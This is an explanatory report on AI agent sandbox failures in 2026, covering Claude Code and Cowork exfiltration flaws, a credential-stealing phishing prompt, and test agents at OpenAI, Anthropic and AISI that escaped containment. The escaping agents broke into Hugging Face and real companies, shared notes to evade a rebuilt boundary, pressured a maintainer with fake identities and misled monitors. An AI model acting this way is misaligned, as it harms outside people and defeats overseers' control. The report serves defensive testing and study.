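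A test that begins with a session already running can't find flaws like these. The permission prompts and the sandbox might both pass, because the harm happens before either applies. Tests of the model would miss the flaws too. The model didn't choose to run the hook, so even a model that resisted every planted instruction wouldn't have prevented the harm.

Anthropic's fix was to read and run nothing in the project's settings until the user accepts the trust prompt. Donenfeld and Vanunu also describe a clearer warning as part of the fix for the first flaw. Rashidi confirmed from the US vulnerability database that Anthropic had fixed the other two in versions 1.0.111 and 2.0.65. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet.

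A later flaw took effect only after a session ended. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-25725*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, Claude Code's sandbox failed to protect one settings file if the file didn't exist at startup. Malicious code in the sandbox could create the file and fill it with commands that would run outside the sandbox the next time the user started Claude Code. A tester who stopped watching when the session closed would have missed those commands running. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2.

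Anthropic still warns in its documentation of a related limit in its standalone sandbox program. On Linux, the program lists the protected files at launch and leaves out any that a session creates later. Anthropic tells users to review those files after unattended work.

### A phishing exercise that succeeded 24 times out of 25

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested whether a colleague would run a malicious prompt. The researcher sent the colleague an ordinary-looking email asking for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt contained routine setup steps, along with instructions to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. The colleague ran it. Anthropic then repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of them.

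If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this prompt's success rate is about 80% to almost 100%. The exercise doesn't show how often employees would fall for such an email, because Anthropic describes only one who did. It also gives little evidence about other prompts, which might look more suspicious to Claude.

Even so, the phishing exercise contrasts sharply with the 0.1% single-attempt rate for Claude Opus 4.7 on Gray Swan's benchmark. Training can teach a model to give planted text less authority than the user, but in the phishing exercise the instructions came from the user. Anthropic's model-level defences look for actions that don't fit what the user wants, so they had nothing to detect. Anthropic adds that a human contractor would have followed the same script.

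Training Claude to refuse every request involving credentials would probably stop this prompt, but it would also interfere with legitimate work, such as connecting a program to a company's servers. Anthropic relied on the environment instead. Network rules can block connections to the outside server whatever the user asked for, and file rules can keep the agent from reading the credentials. The sandbox's default file rules don't block that access, so a developer who keeps the defaults depends on the network rules alone.

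The exercise also created a risk when staff shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack, which some of the company's agents read. After someone pointed this out, staff added a distinctive piece of text to the conversation so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Data that left through an approved service

Cowork's virtual machine could contact only approved domains, including the one for Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a file with hidden instructions could get Claude to upload the user's other files through the API to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network proxy allowed the upload because it checked only whether the domain was on the approved list.

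Anthropic had known about the underlying problem before it released Cowork. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* reported the same flaw in claude.ai on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report within an hour, saying it was a model safety issue and outside the scope of its security programme. Five days later it said closing the report had been a mistake. The flaw was still there in January 2026, when PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated it in Cowork two days after its release.

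PromptArmor first tried the attack on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It then got a similar result with Claude Opus 4.5, which was known to resist planted instructions better. The attack might have failed more often against a stronger model, but the route out would have stayed open.

Cowork's proxy could pass the obvious test of a network allowlist, which is to try some approved addresses and some unapproved ones. To find this flaw, a tester also had to ask what someone could do at each approved address, and on whose behalf. Anthropic had thought of the list as a set of safe destinations. It now says that approving a domain gives the agent every function available there, including any that an attacker can use.

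Embrace The Red had suggested letting Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic's eventual fix works on much the same principle. A new proxy inside the virtual machine rejects any request to Anthropic's service that doesn't carry the machine's own session token. Anthropic couldn't check this on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer.

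The repair covers Anthropic's service. Embrace The Red thought it quite possible that other approved domains could leak data in similar ways, and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns about approving broad domains such as GitHub. Claude Code's standard proxy checks only the name of the requested site and doesn't read encrypted traffic. Companies can install a proxy that does, but they then have to maintain it and give it access to everything the agent sends.

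### Why a sound sandbox wasn't enough

An isolation layer stops code from leaving except through allowed routes, but it doesn't protect against a poor choice of routes. The files left Cowork's virtual machine without breaking its isolation, and in the first Claude Code flaws the product itself ran the stranger's commands.

Suppose an attacker with budget $B$ has $m$ possible routes, such as breaking the sandbox, planting project settings or misusing an approved service. Let $r_j$ be the highest failure rate the attacker can achieve using only route $j$. The worst-case rate for the whole product is then at least as high as the rate for the easiest route:

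$$R_{\text{worst}}(B) \;\ge\; \max(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_m).$$

Suppose an attacker succeeds 0.1% of the time by breaking the sandbox and 90% of the time by misusing an approved service. Making the sandbox ten times harder to break leaves the attacker's best success rate at 90%, even though a test of the sandbox alone would show a large improvement. The true worst-case rate can also be higher than any single $r_j$, because an attacker may combine routes.

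A team could test the whole product by putting a fake confidential document in Cowork's shared folder and counting a failure if the document reached anyone else by any route. The testers would control whatever a stranger could control, including emails to the user. This is slower and harder to repeat than testing one component, and a failure may take longer to trace, so developers still need component tests. But passing all the component tests doesn't rule out a leak.

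*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reported in July that Pillar Security had found boundary failures in four coding agents other than Anthropic's. Most of the failures involved trusted software outside the sandbox.

### Cowork's virtual machine after May

Two months after Anthropic described its designs, researchers at Accomplish AI reported a way to escape Cowork's virtual machine on Macs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, they used a flaw in the Linux kernel to take full control inside the virtual machine and could then read files across the Mac, including cloud credentials.

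Techzine reports that the virtual machine had write access to the Mac's file system. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement in May that only the chosen folder and Claude's settings folder were visible inside the virtual machine. The two accounts could both be accurate if restrictions inside the virtual machine hid everything else from ordinary programs. Taking full control of the virtual machine would then have removed those restrictions. Anthropic had said that only two of the virtual machine's six main protections would survive such a takeover, because the other four depended on the kernel inside it.

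A tester who checked only whether an ordinary program could see the user's other files might therefore have been reassured. It would have been better to assume that the agent already had full control of the virtual machine, and then check what it could reach.

Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users were potentially vulnerable. OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026) describes these users as exposed, but that isn't evidence that anyone stole their files. TechRadar reports that Anthropic has since made Cowork run in the cloud by default, and that people who still run it locally have to tighten their own settings. Cowork's default is now closer to claude.ai's design.

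SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that the security company Armadin gained full control inside Cowork's sandbox on Windows and found a second flaw that removed the sandbox's network restrictions. Anthropic replied that the report didn't qualify as a security issue because an attacker would already need to be running code on the user's computer.

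That is a reasonable boundary for the threat model. Cowork's virtual machine is meant to protect the computer from the agent, and an attacker already running programs as the user can usually read the user's files without Cowork. But the reply does not address the possibility that an intruder who moved into the virtual machine could be harder for a company's security software to notice.

NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail*, a US government vulnerability record, describes a flaw in some versions of Cowork. They checked that the virtual machine's disk image was present and had the right version marker, but not that its contents were unchanged. An attacker already on the Mac could alter the image so that their code ran in the virtual machine every time it started.

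### Custom parts and long-tested ones

Anthropic concluded in May that the weakest layer is usually the one a company builds itself. In its products, the proxy that Anthropic wrote to enforce the network allowlist had failed, while the hypervisors (the programs that run virtual machines), gVisor and the Linux filter that limits a program's requests to the kernel had all been dependable.

One reason is that skilled attackers have spent years looking for flaws in the standard components, and a flaw found in one product is then fixed for everyone. Far fewer people have tried to break a new proxy. The proxy also has to make product-specific decisions, such as which Anthropic account a Cowork user should be able to upload to, and no standard component comes with a rule for that.

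SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan described two ways around Claude Code's network proxy. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026), an attacker could have combined one flaw with prompt injection to send data to unauthorised destinations.

Long-tested parts can also fail because of how a company connects them. The settings file in Claude Code was unprotected because Anthropic had given bubblewrap, the standard Linux tool underneath, an incomplete set of rules, not because bubblewrap itself had a bug. Cowork's access to the Mac's file system looks like a similar mistake.

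Anthropic's conclusion is based on only three products, though, and researchers may examine new software more closely because they expect flaws there. The escape that Accomplish AI reported in July began with a bug in the Linux kernel, which is among the most heavily tested software. Developers have good reason to prefer standard components, but they should still consider what happens if one fails.

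Some custom parts are unavoidable. To fix the leak through its own service, Anthropic wrote another proxy and put it inside the virtual machine, where code that took full control of the machine might be able to tamper with it. Before launching claude.ai, Anthropic had concentrated its review on the newer parts, where weak points were likely, but it still didn't find them all.

### Comparing sandbox engines with no agent involved

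Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares the security of five products' engines, the software that does the isolating. Unlike SandboxEscapeBench, the study looked for signs of weakness in the engines as their developers ship them. It ran no agents and attempted no escapes.

To estimate the attack surface, Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked whether code in each sandbox could reach 14 system features that past attacks had exploited. They also counted flaws published in the two years to May 2026 and recorded how quickly each product adopted new versions of its engine.

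| Product (engine) | Type | Features reachable, of 14 | Published engine flaws | Flaws that might allow escape | Engine updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Kernel substitute | 5 | 3 | 0 | Continuous |
| e2b, self-hosted (Firecracker) | Small virtual machine | 7 | 2 | 2 | None for 399 days |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | Small virtual machine | 11 | 0 | 0 | Every 1–3 months |
| daytona (runc) | Container | 11 | 4 | 4 | Current by default |
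| arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | Small virtual machine | 12 | 2 | 1 | None for at least 471 days |

The columns often lead to different conclusions, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov refuse to combine them into one score. Firecracker lets its own process make very few types of request to the host kernel, yet both of its published flaws could affect the host. A small attack surface limits how much code an attacker can reach, but that code can still contain bugs.

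The number of published flaws is even harder to interpret. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found none for libkrun, but they also found no public programme of fuzzing (automatically feeding software huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail). They treat libkrun's security as unmeasured. gVisor had more published flaws than Firecracker, but none allowed an escape, and it gets continuous public fuzzing. Its developers also released fixes for recent flaws 165 to 458 days before the flaws became public.

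These counts leave out the Linux kernel, which had about 3,500 published flaws in the same two years, compared with 11 for all five engines combined. Code in a container such as daytona's can exploit kernel flaws directly, while code in a small virtual machine usually needs a second flaw to reach the host.

Patching depends heavily on the product. arrakis stayed on an old version of Cloud Hypervisor through 12 newer releases, two of which fixed serious flaws. A company using arrakis had the stronger type of boundary but lacked those fixes. daytona's default installation included the latest fixes, but it ran containers with extensive privileges that prevented customers from adding several standard protections.

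A company choosing an engine can use these ratings to rule out poor options and to ask suppliers about updates. It can't use them to calculate the probability of escape, because a reachable feature may contain no usable flaw and a serious flaw may not have been published yet. The ratings also depend on default settings on one type of server and will go out of date as soon as a product updates its engine.

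They also depend on the threat model. Andronchik and Lokhmakov assume that one organisation runs untrusted code on its own machines, and they exclude attacks between customers. gVisor did best on most of their measures, but protecting customers from each other is one of the main reasons Anthropic needs it in claude.ai.

The study leaves network rules and the handling of secrets to later work, so Cowork's engine would have received the same ratings before and after Anthropic stopped attackers from receiving users' files through its own service.

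## Two 2026 failures in which agents under test reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into real companies' systems while trying to solve a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's agents got through a boundary that the company had built and tested. Anthropic's agents already had internet access because a partner's test environment was misconfigured.

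### The package store at OpenAI

ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must find a security flaw in software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI runs the benchmark without the classifiers that stop its released models from hacking, to measure the most a model can do. In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size that it never meant to release.

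The agents had no direct internet access but needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them contact an Artifactory server it ran inside the research network. Artifactory, made by JFrog, downloads packages from public registries and keeps copies. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated". The server could reach the internet, so the isolation depended on the agents being unable to make it fetch anything except packages.

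### What OpenAI noticed, and when

Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. Two outside research organisations reported on the incident the same day, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What staff noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note for other agents in the package store | |
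| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | Around this time, a team saw an agent using the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator rights over the store and scanned the research network | An alert went off, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Opened a security incident, rebuilt the store and restarted the tests |
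| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July, and it went public the next day |

The first notes were unrelated to hacking. An agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't download, so it left a message in the package store asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and replied, and the store gradually became a message board.

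The alert on 27 June was OpenAI's best chance to prevent the break-in. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the store to exchange messages and move around the network, but they let the run continue. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with the outage a week later didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. They treated the outage as a compromised server, so they removed the credentials the agents had shared, blocked the flaw they knew about and rebuilt the store.

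The repair seemed to work at first. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed, but about 35 hours later an agent succeeded.

Agents that were stuck on their tasks guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions. They collected login credentials that users had accidentally published and used them with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on 41 of its servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to one server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

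Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it publicly three days before OpenAI's alert of 19 July, which concerned OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's first disclosure credits its own security team with discovering the activity, but this is true only of that alert. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI-based alarm system caught the intrusion and how the company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, without knowing whose models it was dealing with. Commercial AI services refused to process the attack records because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran a freely downloadable model on its own machines.

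### A determined attacker made of separate runs

The persistence of the attack on Hugging Face came from thousands of separate attempts that could build on each other. No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and no agent had weeks to work on it.

Suppose that getting out of a sandbox takes $m$ discoveries and that each run has a probability $q$ of making any one of them. If $N$ runs share nothing, a single run has to make every discovery itself. If the runs instead take place in $m$ equal batches, and each batch can read what the previous one found, each discovery only has to be made once. The chances of an escape are

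$$P_{\text{alone}} = 1-\left(1-q^m\right)^N, \qquad P_{\text{shared}} = \left[\,1-(1-q)^{N/m}\,\right]^m.$$

With three discoveries, a 1% chance of each and 1,000 runs, the chance of an escape is 0.1% if the runs work alone and about 90% if they share notes. Real discoveries vary in difficulty and the notes can be wrong, so these figures only illustrate the size of the effect. A tester who measured single runs in a freshly reset environment would estimate a chance close to 0.1%.

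The adversary's budget $B$ was therefore the combined work of all runs that could reach the package store, including runs of different models. On 19 July, agents running another internal model found decryption material and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. The next day, OpenAI disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created.

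In one training run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them as training went on. Some of this probing helped them complete tasks and so earned them reward, which meant that OpenAI's own training made later versions more likely to do it.

The agents had a reason to keep searching because the benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, some of which may be impossible. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in.

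Most of the agents already had the right answer to their task, because they had found out how to derive it from code published online. But they had read that the benchmark checks how a model got its answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include that check, so the break-in didn't raise their scores.

The agents were not well organised and got in each other's way. Some read the message board, judged the activity unethical and left. Some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But the safety of the boundary depended on the least restrained agents, because any agent that went ahead could use everything the others had posted.

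OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The break-in itself was unusual, but by July this combination was no longer rare at OpenAI. Agents with blocked tasks had already turned to the package store in May and taken it over in June. OpenAI is more convincing when it advises other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction.

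By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models earn reward for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold. In September, according to Green, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest internal model because an agent had used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. This incident was much smaller, but an agent had again used a supporting network service to get out.

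### Claude's missing boundary

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them.

All three happened in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills. Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup, and Claude did have access. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look.

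Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't get into its fictional target, so it looked further and found a real company with almost the same name. It attacked that company in four runs and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, Python's public software registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

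These attacks relied on basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, and the two companies that Anthropic first managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

Anthropic's first search also missed a group of runs with internet access, which the company found in August while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR. In one of them, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it tried seven more times. It then found another organisation's machine, took administrator access with a password it found there, and read one person's private information.

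Anthropic's first search failed because the 141,006 transcripts it covered didn't include every incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and evaluations unrelated to hacking. An automatic scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

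Finding all four again is only modest evidence that the search was thorough. If the search detected each serious incident with probability $r$, it would find all four with probability $r^4$, which is above 5% for any $r$ above 0.47. A search that missed half of all serious incidents could therefore still have found these four. Anthropic also knew about them when it designed the search, so finding them was an easier test than finding unknown incidents.

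### What the models seemed to believe

Anthropic published its alignment assessment on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The assessment attributes the incidents to the open connection and to two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to risk harm for the sake of a narrow task.

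The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each result from the incident separately to other copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised a sign of the real internet at only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the malicious package, after adding evidence that the internet was real. The model said its target might be real in about 88% of these reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only a flat statement that a machine was on the public internet stopped it from using that route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of reruns.

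Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. In unchanged reruns, it engaged with the real site about 69% of the time. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to about 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. An explicit statement of what was off limits might well have prevented the incident.

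Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's limits immediately before a harmful action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The runs in which the model reached a real target lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a rule stated only at the start could have lost much of its effect long before that point.

In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model, the internal one, stopped by itself after realising its target was real. The September assessment suggests that this was luck. When Anthropic reran the model from the same point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

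### Tests that could have exposed each failure

In Claude's case, someone could have tried to connect to an outside server before the evaluation started. This check takes seconds and doesn't require an AI model, but it has to cover every machine an agent can reach. Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found during the exercise, so an attempt from its starting machine might have been blocked.

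Watching what agents did was a much slower way to find the fault. Only six of the 141,006 runs in the first search ended in a break-in, so a reviewer picking runs at random would have had to read about 23,500, on average, to find one. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the runs finished.

OpenAI's boundary would probably have passed the connection check. When an agent took control of its virtual machine on 9 July and tried to reach the internet directly, the network controls blocked it, but it got out through the package store instead.

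OpenAI could have found this weakness on paper, without knowing of any particular flaw in Artifactory, by assuming that an attacker had taken over the store and working out what the attacker could then reach. That included the internet and every other agent that used the same server. The exercise wouldn't have shown how likely a takeover was, but OpenAI could have used it to decide whether the whole boundary should depend on one program.

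OpenAI could also have told its models to escape and given them enough time to try. The number of test runs matters because the real evaluation will run many times. If agents escaped in one run out of 500, 20 test runs would have a 4% chance of including an escape, while an evaluation of 1,000 runs would have an 86% chance. The test would also have to let agents find what earlier agents had left behind, since resetting the environment after every run would remove the method that OpenAI's agents relied on.

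OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox but doesn't describe the tests in detail, so they may have been good tests that missed unknown flaws. The events of May and June were a more realistic test than any OpenAI could have planned, and the boundary failed. OpenAI had this result before the attack on Hugging Face but didn't act on it in time.

### The UK institute's open connection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a third case on 4 August, after Anthropic's first disclosure. The agents in this case, unlike those in the other two, had permission to use the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had turned on access so that agents could download tools, as it usually did in hacking tests. The agents ran in virtual machines that kept them away from the institute's other systems, and none tried to break out.

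The agents used the internet to target people. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left.

One of the 10 runs with unsanctioned actions used GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine apparently all used Mythos 5, which would be 21% of its 43 runs. That rate is too high to dismiss as a freak event, although the runs weren't fully independent because of the messages.

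AISI noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. It ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. No test of the sandbox would have predicted this, because the sandbox worked as AISI had designed it. The mistake was in the threat model, which covered harm to the institute's own systems but not to people outside it. AISI says it had once judged the risk of open access acceptable and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

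### New rules for running dangerous tests

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. Anthropic asks the same of outside organisations that test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking. Unless a test needs the internet, the only outside connection should be to the model, and the tester must verify this before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model examine the sandbox's settings and then try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox, as in SandboxEscapeBench. Anthropic recommends testing this extensively because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs.

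OpenAI removed Artifactory from the containers its research agents use. High-risk code now has to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and high-risk agents can't reach the internet, even indirectly, except for cached material. OpenAI says the new design allows for an attacker already controlling any one machine or service, which is the assumption it needed to make about the package store. It also plans to have its own models attack these boundaries continuously, which makes sense in a research network that staff are always changing.

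Both companies now monitor these tests while they run. At Anthropic, a classifier looks for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI has another model read the agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The responders on 27 June already knew the alarm was real, so under that rule they would have been expected to pause the run if the system had rated the alert serious enough.

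OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, it had improved the monitor's ability to catch these behaviours after studying the incident, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitor would detect a future attack than that it can detect this one.

Reading a model's reasoning can help a monitor or mislead it. OpenAI's agents wrote openly about what they were doing, which made them easier to catch. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which misled one of Anthropic's monitors into flagging only about 1% of its actions. With the reasoning removed, the same monitor flagged about 50%. For the internal model, however, Anthropic found that the monitor probably depended on the reasoning, because the actions alone didn't clearly show that anyone had come to harm. A tester would do better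 to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either version raises an alarm.

When Anthropic tried auto mode on the same records, it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Anthropic thinks the internal model's run looked too much like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow. Hacking tests are hard to monitor because the monitor has to let an agent attack some machines and stop it from attacking others, so it needs an exact list of the machines in the exercise.

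Anthropic therefore wants every prompt to list what is in scope and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if the connection turns out to be open. The statement "You do not have internet access" is false in that case, and it gave Claude a reason to think that the real internet was part of the simulation.

Anthropic also asks partners to confirm that each task has a solution, since agents facing an impossible one tend to look for a way around it. This is hard for a benchmark like ExploitGym, because a task that no model has solved may be impossible or may be one that would reveal a new model's abilities. Dropping all 198 unsolved tasks would therefore make the benchmark safer but less informative. A human expert's solution, where one exists, would confirm that a task can be solved. For the other tasks, testers could let the agent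 report that it is stuck and make sure that the command for stopping works, which it didn't for Opus 4.6.

Some protections might barely interfere with the tests. OpenAI ran its agents without the classifiers that block hacking because those would have prevented the measurement. But it also left out the standing instructions that tell its released agents to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments after the incident, agents with the production instructions and software attacked systems outside the task less than a hundredth as often. An instruction to leave other systems alone shouldn't stop a capable model from solving the task in the intended way, although OpenAI would need to check that it doesn't lower scores. Some agents would ignore the instruction, so the sandbox would still have to contain them.
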